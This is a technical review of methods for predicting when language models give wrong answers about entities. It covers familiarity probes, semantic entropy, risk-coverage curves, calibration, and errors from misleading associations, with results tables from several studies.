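| Familiarity probe | before the answer | 0.764 | 0.409 | 0.914 | 0.722 |
| Dispersion | before the answer | 0.675 | 0.262 | 0.866 | 0.656 |
| First-token entropy | before the answer | 0.661 | 0.355 | 0.441 | 0.629 |
| Semantic entropy | after five answers | 0.805 | 0.761 | 0.806 | 0.782 |
| D²HScore | after one answer | 0.696 | 0.768 | 0.409 | 0.229 |
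| EigenTrack | after one answer | 0.684 | 0.748 | 0.503 | 0.490 |
| MIND | after one answer | 0.528 | 0.778 | 0.782 | 0.858 |

First-token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible first tokens. The last three methods score the activations of a finished answer. Brzezinka had to adapt all three, so their results are weak evidence of how well the original versions work.

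Semantic entropy is the only method that scores above 0.75 in all four models. However, the difference between the best and second-best methods is not statistically reliable in any model, so the table is better evidence about overall patterns than about any single ranking.

How the methods rank depends on the task. The probe distinguishes real entities from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with only 0.48 to 0.75 for semantic entropy. A model that makes up a different career each time for an invented athlete may do the same for an obscure real one. Disagreement among the answers then doesn't show which athlete is real, but it correctly marks both sets of answers as unreliable.

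#### Why Gemma's score falls below chance

Gemma scored 0.409 because the grader counted many refusals as correct, which also explains its flat accuracy curve. A later check identified 543 refusals, and the grader had counted 327 of them as correct. Gemma refuses mostly when a name is unfamiliar, so many low familiarity scores came with the label "correct", and Gemma appears to be right more often about less familiar entities.

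The same labels inflate the scores of methods that use finished answers. If Gemma refuses five times in a row, the answers agree, so semantic entropy is zero and the method predicts a correct answer. The grader recorded the refusals as correct, so that prediction counts as right. Removing the refusals does not make the comparison reliable, because Gemma was mostly right about only 13 of the 149 entities it did answer questions about, which is too few to estimate how well any method predicts its errors.

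Qwen3-14B has the opposite problem. It has the highest score in the table, 0.914, but it was mostly right about only 7 of the 240 entities, so moving one of those seven from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by about 0.14. Bielik's 0.764 is a better guide to what a familiarity probe can do. PLLuM's 0.722 is based on 25 correct entities.

### Deciding when to answer

A developer could set a threshold on the familiarity score and have the model answer from memory only when the score is above it. Otherwise, the system looks the name up or declines to answer. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers from memory, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if the model makes fewer errors on names with higher scores.

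To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers calculate the risk at every possible coverage and take the average. This is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, and lower is better. Take five questions, sorted from the most familiar name to the least:

| Question | Answer | Coverage | Wrong so far | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 20% | 0 of 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | right | 40% | 0 of 2 | 0.00 |
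| 3 | wrong | 60% | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| 4 | right | 80% | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | wrong | 100% | 2 of 5 | 0.40 |

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{0 + 0 + 0.33 + 0.25 + 0.40}{5} \approx 0.20$$

If both wrong answers came last, the AURC would be 0.13, the lowest possible with two errors in five answers. A random order would give 0.40 on average, the same as the overall error rate. So an AURC is hard to interpret without the model's error rate.

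Brzezinka calculated the AURC for the same four models. The last column is the macro average, which gives each model equal weight.

| Method | Bielik 11B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3-14B | PLLuM 12B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.697 | 0.381 | 0.944 | 0.811 | 0.708 |
| MIND | 0.785 | 0.353 | 0.967 | 0.841 | 0.737 |
| EigenTrack | 0.712 | 0.383 | 0.964 | 0.909 | 0.742 |
| D²HScore | 0.728 | 0.405 | 0.986 | 0.972 | 0.773 |
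| Familiarity probe | 0.701 | 0.712 | 0.923 | 0.852 | 0.797 |
| Error rate with no threshold | 0.841 | 0.600 | 0.978 | 0.922 | 0.835 |

The probe has the worst average of the five methods, almost entirely because of Gemma and the refusals marked as correct. On the other three models, the probe averages 0.825 and semantic entropy 0.817, while the three methods that use a single answer average between 0.86 and 0.90. When Brzezinka removed the refusals, no method worked on Gemma, with all scoring between 0.83 and 0.93, around the error rate of 0.90.

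The other values look poor mainly because the models answer correctly about so few of these entities. Even a score that ranked every correct entity ahead of every wrong one would have an AURC of about 0.55 for Bielik, 0.72 for PLLuM and 0.90 for Qwen. The probe achieves about half of the possible improvement for Bielik, a third for PLLuM and two thirds for Qwen.

The comparison may also have favored the probe, which had learned to rank invented names last. The error rates imply that the calculation included the 80 invented names, since 7 correct entities out of 320 give Qwen's error rate of 0.978, whereas 7 out of 240 would give 0.971. The probe might compare less well on real names alone.

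#### Cost

The probe needs only the forward pass that processes the question, whereas semantic entropy needs five generated answers and a call to another model that groups them by meaning. Ji and colleagues' network made a prediction in 0.05 seconds, while generating an answer of up to 50 tokens took 3.37 seconds.

A system can use a score that is ready before the answer to send the question to a search engine first, whereas it can use semantic entropy only to reject answers the model has already produced. Among the methods available before the answer, the probe had the lowest AURC for Bielik and Gemma, tied with dispersion for PLLuM, and was slightly worse than dispersion for Qwen (0.923 against 0.916).

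For entities like these, the score is much more useful for deciding when to look a name up than for deciding when to abstain. Bielik's AURC of 0.701 means that, averaged over all thresholds, about 70% of the answers it gives from memory are still wrong.

#### Calibration

A developer may want to treat the score as a probability, for example to look up any name for which the model has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. The score then has to be calibrated, meaning that the model is wrong on 20% of the names that get a 20% estimate. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Predictions are sorted into bins, and the ECE is the average gap between a bin's mean prediction and the observed frequency of wrong answers, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

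When Brzezinka treated the familiarity probe's output as the probability that the answer would be correct, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.41 to 0.64, because the output estimates the probability that the name is real. Repeating the Platt scaling with the graded answers as labels reduced the ECE to between 0.000 and 0.063.

This improvement is easy to overrate. A system that predicts a 98% chance of error for every name would be almost perfectly calibrated for Qwen, but it couldn't distinguish the names the model knows from those it doesn't. Good calibration makes a threshold meaningful, but the AURC better measures whether the threshold is useful.

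### What the question alone gives away

Because the text-only predictor succeeds on trivia, correctness probes may mostly detect hard questions. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe several ways this can happen. If a model is good at science and bad at history, the topic alone predicts many of its errors. Yes-or-no questions are easier to guess than open ones. Answer keys can also be incomplete. If a key lists only physics as the field of Daniel Bernoulli, who was also a mathematician, a model that answers "mathematics" can be marked wrong, and a probe can learn which topics have incomplete keys.

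To measure the effect of such shortcuts, Seo and colleagues used a text embedder with 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to store many facts. They trained one classifier on the embedder's output and another on Llama-3-8B's activations to predict Llama's errors. They then repeated the test with topics that did not appear in the training questions and, for Mintaka, without yes-or-no questions. The table shows AUROC.

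| Question set | Version | Small embedder | Llama's activations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | original | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel | new topics | 0.575 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka | original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka | new topics, no yes-or-no questions | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| Explain (long answers) | original | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain (long answers) | new topics | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

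On the original ParaRel, a probe on Llama's activations has an AUROC of 0.888, but a tiny model with no access to Llama scores 0.826. On new topics, both scores fall sharply, and the probe's advantage is about 0.13. For short answers, the activations therefore add some information, but much less than the probe's score alone suggests. For long answers, most of the probe's advantage disappears when the topics are new.

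Seo and colleagues treat the difference between the two scores as the contribution of the model's own state. This estimate is approximate, because the two sources of information overlap and AUROCs are not additive. The embedder may also encode familiarity with some very famous names, in which case the subtraction removes a little familiarity along with the shortcuts.

#### Knowledge that models share

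Ji and colleagues also predicted Llama2's errors from the activations of a different model, Mistral-7B. On question answering, accuracy fell from 82.6% with Llama2's own activations to 81.0% with Mistral's. On the other three tasks they compared, it fell by between 1.7 and 3.8 percentage points. Almost all the information the network used to predict errors was therefore available in a model that did not write the answers.

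A "text-only" predictor can still depend on familiarity, as measured by another model. Models trained on similar text are familiar with the same famous people, so Mistral's familiarity with a name is a good estimate of Llama's. The same may be true of the OpenAI embeddings, which come from a model trained on a great deal of text and could reflect how well known a name is.

This may explain why two results on trivia seem to conflict. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports that a probe on Llama 3.2 3B was 21 percentage points more accurate on TriviaQA than the best of four text baselines. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also took their trivia questions from TriviaQA, but their text-only predictor beat the direction in a similar Llama model. The four baselines used simple features such as word frequencies and question length, and learned from at most 800 questions,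 so they could hardly learn which names are famous. The embedding model could have learned that before anyone trained a classifier on it.

The probe's advantage over text also varies between models. On PopQA, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its margin over the best text baseline was 24.9 points in Llama 3.2 3B but only 4.4 in Qwen3-1.7B. Size does not explain the gap, because Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model and its margin was only 5.8. Refusals do not explain it either, because Llama's margin was still 20.8 points when *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* removed them. The paper suggests the cause is a stage of Llama 3's training that taught it to refuse questions it had been confidently getting wrong. This is plausible, but the two families differ in many other ways.

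Studies of other tasks have found even smaller contributions from activations. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models had to write conclusions from given premises. Four measures of difficulty, such as the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success on new material better than any probe read before the answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that activations raised AUROC by about 0.05 over a baseline that included features of the question, even though the probe read them after the model had written 48 tokens. Difficulty is easier to see in a reasoning problem than in a question about a person, so probes may add more for questions about entities.

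#### Popularity

For entity questions, the most obvious shortcut is popularity. In Bielik 11B and Qwen3-14B, the familiarity score helped to predict errors even after Brzezinka accounted for page views and domain. The likelihood-ratio test behind this result compares a logistic regression that includes the score with one that does not. If $L_1$ and $L_0$ are the probabilities that these two regressions assign to the observed errors, the test statistic is

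$$2\,(\ln L_1 - \ln L_0)$$

If the score were uninformative, this value would exceed 3.8 only about one time in twenty, and Bielik's result corresponds to about 6.2. Qwen's result is less certain because the test uses a large-sample approximation, which may not hold with so few correct entities. Neither result measures how much the predictions improve.

### Correct answers or concentrated ones?

A probe that predicts errors from a model's internal state might be detecting whether the model is about to favour one answer strongly or spread its probability over many, rather than whether the answer will be correct. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for an explanation of this kind in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*.

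They group all the texts a model could write by the answer they give, and add up the probabilities in each group. If $m(a)$ is the total for answer $a$, the concentration is

$$C = \sum_a m(a)^2$$

Concentration is the probability that two independently sampled answers agree. A model that always gives the same answer has a concentration of 1, and one that chooses evenly among ten answers has a concentration of 0.1. The estimate from a set of samples is the fraction of pairs that agree. In the footballer example, three answers are goalkeeper, one is striker and one is coach, so 3 of the 10 pairs agree and the estimate is 0.3. Concentration generally falls as semantic entropy rises.

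Yu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict concentration from activations at the final prompt token in four Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 models. On new questions, the rank correlation between predicted and actual concentration was 0.68 to 0.75 for school maths problems and 0.38 to 0.68 for multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety. So before the model starts answering, its activations indicate roughly how consistent its answers would be.

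This is consistent with the trivia direction's failure on school maths, because Yu and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of question, whereas Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested transfer to a different kind.

Consistent answers are more often right than inconsistent ones, so a probe trained on correctness could succeed by learning how concentrated the model's answers are. The best evidence that this happens comes from probes that read activations after an answer. Yu and colleagues trained probes on multiple-choice science questions, using only pairs of wrong answers, to give a higher score to the answer the model assigned more probability. On new questions, these probes gave the correct option the highest score 70 to 83% of the time.

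In a second test, the researchers trained probes to prefer right answers, but used only questions where the model assigned a higher probability to a wrong answer. On new questions, in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, these probes chose the right answer less often than a simple comparison of answer probabilities did. The probes had apparently learned to prefer improbable answers, even though their labels marked which answers were correct.

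Neither test covers probes read before the answer or open questions about entities. But the account fits a result from Seo and colleagues, who instructed Llama-3-8B to answer in one word and predicted its errors using only the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. These probabilities roughly measure how concentrated the model's answers are. On new topics, they predicted errors better than the activations did, with an AUROC of 0.731 against 0.703 on ParaRel and 0.755 against 0.728 on Mintaka.

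One could test the idea on entities by keeping only the questions for which all the sampled answers agree. Concentration is then the same for every question, so a probe that detects only concentration should do no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the idea is right, a probe should also miss errors that the model makes consistently, such as those caused by a strong association with the wrong answer.

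### Flagging invented entities in long answers

All these probes read the question, but in a long answer the model introduces new names. A summary of a legal dispute, for example, may list court cases, some of them invented, and a probe applied at the end of the question can't show which ones. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) applies the probe to the answer instead.

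Their detector reads an intermediate layer at every token the model writes and estimates the probability $p_i$ that token $i$ belongs to a hallucinated entity. The training labels apply to whole entities. Every token of a hallucinated entity counts as positive, while tokens of supported entities and all the words in between count as negative. To judge an entity $s$, the researchers take the highest probability among its tokens:

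$$\text{score}(s) = \max_{i \in s} p_i$$

If an invented case name has three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, its score is the maximum, 0.7. This makes sense because the first token of a name often reveals little, but longer names have more chances to produce a high value by accident.

The labels also count an entity as hallucinated when there was not enough information to verify it. Some real but obscure entities will fall into this group, so the detector may learn to flag entities for being obscure as well as for being invented. Familiarity probes trained on famous and invented names have the same ambiguity.

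In one version, Obeso and colleagues train small additions to the language model's weights together with the probe. These additions could change what the model writes, so they add a penalty for changing its behaviour. The simpler version leaves the model unchanged.

Entities suit this kind of monitoring because each one occupies a specific span of tokens. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that checking a whole claim often means waiting for the sentence to end and then extracting the claim, which delays the warning. A system that flags a name as soon as the model has written it could look the name up before the model builds on it in the next sentence. The same study also reports better detection with a non-linear probe than with a linear one.

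## Wrong answers about entities the model recognises

A model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may answer "Chicago" both when asked where he studied and when asked where he was born. Cheang and colleagues count the first answer as correct, but the second is wrong because he was born in Honolulu. A familiarity score measures how well the model recognises his name, so it is high for both questions and does not reveal the error.

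### Sorting errors by how much they depend on the name

Cheang and colleagues call the Chicago error an associated hallucination, a wrong answer that the model reaches through associations it learned about the entity. An unassociated hallucination is a wrong answer that hardly depends on such associations. An example is "Portland" as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, about whom the model has learned almost nothing.

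To find both kinds, they used 12,293 facts about people from Wikidata to write prompts for LLaMA-3-8B to complete, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". Other prompts covered the person's mother, spouse or date of birth. They marked each answer right or wrong. They also ran the prompts with attention to the name blocked, so that later tokens could get no information from it, and measured how much the probabilities of the possible next tokens changed.

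The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ holds the probabilities before blocking, $Q$ those after it, and $M$ the average of the two, then

$$\text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing, and it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose blocking the name lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 0.9 to 0.1. If we treat all other tokens as one, the divergence is 0.37. If blocking lowers the probability of "Portland" only from 0.20 to 0.15, the divergence is 0.002.

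Wrong answers whose divergence is above the average for right answers count as associated, and the rest count as unassociated.

| Answers | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

This cut-off is strict because many right answers must also fall below their own average. Some errors in the last row therefore depend on the name as much as ordinary right answers do, so more than 1,406 errors may come from learned associations.

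The opposite mistake is also possible, because an answer can depend on the name even if the person never appeared in the model's training data. For example, a Polish surname makes Polish first names more likely for the father, and blocking the name would remove that clue. Such guesses seem to pass the cut-off rarely, because associated errors make up only 1% of answers about the least popular people.

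### What follows from the labels alone

Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by blocking later tokens' attention to the name. As they acknowledge, this guarantees that attention to the name matters more for associated errors than for unassociated ones. As independent checks, they corrupted the vectors at the name or at the final prompt token. Both interventions changed the output strongly for right answers and associated errors, but only weakly for unassociated errors. The check at the name is less independent than they suggest, because those vectors can influence the answer only through the same attention that was blocked to sort the errors.

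The length of the vectors at the name is better evidence, because measuring it doesn't require changing attention. In LLaMA, only the vectors for unassociated errors were shorter than those for right answers. The popularity of the people in each group, based on Wikipedia page views, is also measured independently of the sorting.

At the final prompt token, the vectors for unassociated errors resemble one another, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 at layer 25. The average is about 0.2 among right answers and among associated errors, whose vectors contain more information about the particular person. The silhouette coefficient is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. It was 0.397 between right answers and unassociated errors but 0.002 between right answers and associated errors. The labelling doesn't require this overlap to be complete, so a trained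 probe might still find a direction that separates right answers from associated errors.

### Detecting each kind of error

Cheang and colleagues trained detectors on 1,000 right answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, then tested them on 200 new answers of each type. They separately tested agreement among five sampled answers. The table shows the AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Method | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
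|---|---|---|
| Probe at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Every method works well on unassociated errors and poorly on associated ones. At a threshold of 0.5, the last-token detector caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged about 8% of right answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of right answers.

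The probe at the name reached only 0.65 on these prompts, even though the relation ("the father of") comes before the name, so the name's vector could have held information about both. That is a worse result than the same score would be on the Obama prompts, where the name comes first and its vector can't reflect which question follows.

Even the 0.69 may owe nothing to correctness. All associated errors lie above the average divergence for right answers, whereas right answers lie on both sides of it. Suppose half of the right answers fall below the average, and the other half depend on the name about as strongly as the associated errors do. A score that measured only dependence on the name would rank every associated error above the lower half and above about half of the upper half, for an AUROC of

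$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

A probe could therefore beat 0.69 by detecting how strongly the answer depends on the name, without any information about whether it is true.

A developer who saw only an overall score would have no reason to suspect this weakness. In LLaMA, 84% of all errors are unassociated, so a single probe with an AUROC of 0.93 on those and 0.69 on the other 16%, which are harder to detect, would have an AUROC of 0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69, or 0.89, on all errors together.

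#### Errors that the model repeats

Sampling several answers helps little with associated errors because the model tends to give the same wrong answer each time. Darshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, studied these repeated errors in four models on three sets of factual questions. They sampled three answers per question and separated errors where the answer stayed the same from errors where it varied. For example, one model gave baseball as Masahito Noto's sport all three times, but the correct answer was football.

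Disagreement among the answers separated varying errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96, but for repeated errors the AUROC was only 0.34 to 0.55. Much of this gap also comes from the labels, because agreement among the answers defines the groups. Darshan and colleagues kept the groups fixed and measured how much the full responses differed in wording or meaning. The gap shrank from between 0.35 and 0.46 to between 0.08 and 0.29, but remained in all twelve combinations of model and question set. These measures still compare several samples, so they are only partly independent of the labels. A stricter test used signals from one answer at a time in the two models that allowed it. Repeated errors were again harder to detect, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

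A model can repeat an error across samples without associating the wrong answer with the entity. For example, it may repeatedly answer "baseball" for an unfamiliar Japanese athlete because baseball is popular in Japan. Repeated errors made up 59 to 77% of the errors in Qwen2.5 7B and 62 to 67% in Llama 3.1 8B, so agreement among samples is a weak guarantee of correctness.

### Training the model to refuse

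If associated errors and right answers are hard to tell apart in the model's activations, it should be difficult to train the model to refuse only the errors. Cheang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA on 1,000 errors of one kind, paired with refusals, and 1,000 right answers that it was meant to keep.

After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new questions that had led to such errors. It refused questions that had led to associated errors about as often as those it had answered correctly (28% and 29.5%). So it had learned to refuse when it had little information about the person.

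Training directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate on new ones to only 33%. The researchers trained small additions to the weights for one pass through the data, so longer training or more examples might raise it further. But the same amount of training was enough for unassociated errors, so the difference between the two results is informative even if the exact rates are not.

### Errors about popular people

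Associated errors become more common as people become better known, because the model has more associations to draw on. Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by Wikipedia page views. These are the results for the lowest and highest groups in LLaMA:

| People | Right | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most popular | 52% | 14% | 34% |

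Associated errors make up about 1% of errors (1 in 95) for the least popular people and 29% (14 in 48) for the most popular.

A perfect familiarity filter would remove every unassociated error and nothing else. For the most popular people, it would leave 66 of every 100 answers, and 14 of those 66 would still be wrong. The error rate would fall from 48% to 21%.

This matters in ordinary use if, as seems likely, people mostly ask about well-known entities. A test set full of obscure names would then make a detector look more useful than it is in practice. The exact shares apply only to an older model with 8 billion parameters and to questions about relatives and birth dates, which are hard to answer even when the person is famous.

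More recent models also make errors about popular entities. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared three groups of 200 entities at different levels of popularity, measured by the number of Wikidata statements about each entity. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recalled many more facts about popular entities, but its precision (the share of its statements that were correct) was only slightly higher, at 0.792 for the most popular group and 0.757 for the least popular. These figures don't show how many of the errors came from misleading associations.

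Models can still get many facts about famous entities wrong, partly because fame improves their knowledge of some facts more than others. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that models' knowledge of names rises with an entity's prominence, but their knowledge of dates, such as when an organisation was founded, rises only weakly. This fits the idea that a model learns a fact only if that fact itself appears often enough in the training text.

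### Why the wrong association wins

Even a model that has learned the right fact may give the wrong answer if another association is stronger. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, describe this as a competition. Applied to Obama's birthplace, their account gives

$$\frac{P(\text{Honolulu})}{P(\text{Chicago})} \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{Honolulu}}}{\pi_{\text{Chicago}}} \times \frac{P(\text{question} \mid \text{Honolulu})}{P(\text{question} \mid \text{Chicago})}$$

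where $\pi$ is how strong each association is in general, and the second ratio is how well the question fits each one. If Obama's link to Chicago is ten times as strong, the word "born" must favour Honolulu by more than ten to one before the right answer wins.

To test whether frequency has this effect, Tong and colleagues invented 50 pairs of people and trained three models further on facts about them, varying how often one shared fact appeared with each person. As the imbalance grew from none to its maximum, the models' preference for the more frequent match rose from 0.028 to 0.232 in a Qwen2.5 model and from 0.013 to 0.564 in a Ministral model, but only from 0.002 to 0.064 in a Llama model.

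They also measured the strength of associations in questions that ask a model to choose between two scientists, by comparing how often the model mentioned a keyword from the question, such as an award, when describing each scientist. The difference averaged 0.337 for questions the model got wrong and 0.319 for those it got right. Strong associations were therefore about equally common in both, which helps explain why a measure of association strength can't detect these errors.

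*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) used the same kind of question to check whether the model has the necessary facts. For each pair of scientists, it included one question about the fact that rules out the wrong scientist and another about the fact that fits the right one. One version of Claude answered both questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those pairs. These wrong choices made up 61% of all its errors, so most of its errors did not come from missing facts.

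Tong and colleagues built a detector that uses the competition. It removes the keyword that most influenced the answer and runs the model again. If the original answer was wrong, removing the misleading keyword often brings out the right one. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.910 on questions whose underlying facts the model knew. It needs several runs and two candidate answers to compare, so it can't replace a reading that takes little compute and comes before the answer, but it shows that some errors of this kind are detectable.

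### Famous athletes in four sizes of model

The Bielik results show the gap between recognising a person and describing them accurately. Brzezinka measured both on the same 42 famous athletes. An athlete counts as fully correct if all five sampled answers are right. Under strict grading, any factual error makes an answer wrong, while lenient grading allows harmless omissions and answers cut off by the length limit.

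| Model | Probe AUROC, famous and invented | Fully correct, strict | Fully correct, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| Bielik 7B | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model separates famous from invented athletes almost perfectly, but under the strict grading it describes none of the famous ones without error. Small models usually identify the athlete correctly and then add an invented achievement, such as a world championship that Robert Lewandowski never won. The strict grading also marks some answers wrong only because they were cut short, but accuracy rises too steeply with model size under both gradings for this to be the main cause of the errors.

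The table alone doesn't prove Brzezinka's conclusion that familiarity and reliability can't be two views of the same quantity, because a test on which every model scores close to 1 can't show whether familiarity improves with size. In the two Gemma-4 models, whose scores left more room for improvement, the average AUROC of dispersion for separating famous names from invented ones rose from 0.83 in the smaller model to 0.91 in the larger. Both quantities may therefore grow with scale. The safer conclusion is that a model recognises a famous name long before it can describe the person reliably.

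Larger models also give more consistent answers. For famous athletes, the average semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among sampled answers, fell from 0.91 in the smallest model to 0.26 in the largest. This is partly because more of the answers are right, but a model can also repeat the same invented detail in every answer.

#### Can a probe find the errors among famous names?

Brzezinka trained new probes to predict which of the 42 famous athletes each model would get wrong, using the lenient grading and three standards for success. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the number of athletes the model got wrong by that standard.

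| Model | All five answers right | At least four right | At least three right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.681 (36) | 0.824 (31) | 0.584 (23) |
| Bielik 4.5B | 0.762 (26) | 0.807 (17) | 0.796 (6) |
| Bielik 7B | 0.706 (18) | 0.897 (12) | 0.772 (8) |
| Bielik 11B | 0.929 (9) | 0.805 (5) | not computed (1) |

Some of these AUROC values are high, but they change erratically with the number of right answers required to count an athlete as right. In the 7B model, lowering the requirement from five to four moves six athletes from wrong to right, and AUROC rises from 0.706 to 0.897. In the 1.5B model, lowering it from four to three moves eight athletes, and AUROC falls from 0.824 to 0.584.

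The groups are too small to give precise estimates. With 9 errors and 33 successes, as in the 11B model's best result, the AUROC of an uninformative score has a standard deviation of about 0.11, compared with 0.063 for 42 famous and 42 invented names. The permutation floor must therefore be higher here than for those names. The 0.929 may reflect a real signal, but it is one of eleven results and needs to be repeated with more athletes. This experiment could not establish whether activations carry information about errors.

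### Do activations contain information about single facts?

Several studies suggest that activations distinguish facts the model can recall from those it can't. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, start from the same objection, that a model may recall one fact about an entity but not another. Gemma 2 2B recalled some facts but not others for 1,865 of their 3,669 players, films, cities and songs.

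They labelled each fact separately and trained linear probes on prompts such as "The city of birth for the player Youri Djorkaeff is". At the final prompt token, before the model answered, the probes separated known from forgotten facts with an AUROC of about 0.90 in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and 0.85 in Pythia 12B. They rejected other wordings because a probe could exploit differences between the templates.

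The labels "known" and "forgotten" correspond less closely to right and wrong answers than this suggests. A fact counts as known if more of the right answer's tokens are among the model's 500 most probable tokens than among the least probable 30% of its vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse is true. A model could rank the right token 400th, give a wrong answer, and still have the fact labelled known.

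The type of entity also accounts for some of the probe's success. In Gemma 2 2B, 67% of the facts about films were known, but only 31% of those about players. Always guessing the more common label for each type would be right 65% of the time. The probe was right 82% of the time, so it uses more than the type. Its margin over this rule is 17 percentage points, compared with the 31 that Tamoyan and colleagues report over a random baseline.

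When three other facts about the same entity came before the test prompt, the probe's accuracy fell to 65%, compared with 75% after facts about different entities. This might mean the probe relies partly on a general signal about the entity, which the added facts disturb. The added facts could also have changed what the model could recall, which would make some of the original labels wrong.

Aijaz and colleagues report similarly high scores for separating known from unknown questions, from 0.953 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.890 in Gemma 4 31B. But they counted a question as unknown only if the model got it wrong in all eight attempts, and they left out the intermediate cases. They also didn't separate unassociated from associated errors, so the probes may have succeeded mainly on the easier kind.

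#### Hidden knowledge of the right answer

The best evidence that activations carry information about single facts comes from *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025). They gave three models roughly 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. A linear probe then estimated how likely an answer was to be right from the model's activations on the question followed by that answer. They measured knowledge by pairing right and wrong answers to the same question and calculating the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher.

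One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW has an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" almost none. The question had two right and four wrong candidate answers, which make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The answer probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of these pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

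On average, the probe's knowledge score was 40% higher than the best score based on the model's output (57% higher for Gemma and 14% for Llama). For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

Familiarity with the entity in the question can't explain this, because every candidate answers the same question. The result contradicts the claim that activations contain no information about truth beyond what the model has learned about the entity. But it doesn't support probes that read activations before the answer, because this probe needs a candidate answer to judge. Using the probe to choose the best of 1,000 answers also raised accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

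#### Errors despite knowledge

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates a model's errors by whether it can give the right answer under another prompt. The researchers asked each question six times with a neutral prompt. If the model was never right, they attributed the error to missing knowledge. If it was right every time, they asked again with a changed prompt and counted any wrong answer as an error despite knowledge.

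Such errors occurred in 4 to 24% of the questions that the models could otherwise answer correctly. Placing three question-and-answer pairs with wrong answers before the question caused the most errors, but even an instruction to be factual caused some. With that instruction, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

A linear classifier that read activations at the end of the answer sorted responses into right answers, errors from missing knowledge and errors despite knowledge. Its accuracy was about 50% with the milder prompts and 60 to 70% with the wrong examples in the prompt, against 33% by chance. Simhi and colleagues also report that, with the wrong examples, classifiers could predict errors despite knowledge from activations at the last token of the question.

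Separating errors a model makes despite having the relevant knowledge from those it makes because it lacks that knowledge helps in choosing a remedy. Adding an instruction to be accurate regardless of problems in the text corrected 9 to 51% of errors when the model had the knowledge, but at most about 3% when it didn't. Errors from missing knowledge call for a search or a refusal.

However, Simhi and colleagues' distinction between missing knowledge and errors despite knowledge differs from the one between associated and unassociated errors. If a model always answers "Chicago" when asked where Obama was born, they would class the error as missing knowledge, as they would the guess about Brenda Johnston. In their errors despite knowledge, a change of prompt disrupts an answer that is normally right, so detecting these errors doesn't show that a probe can detect a stable false association.

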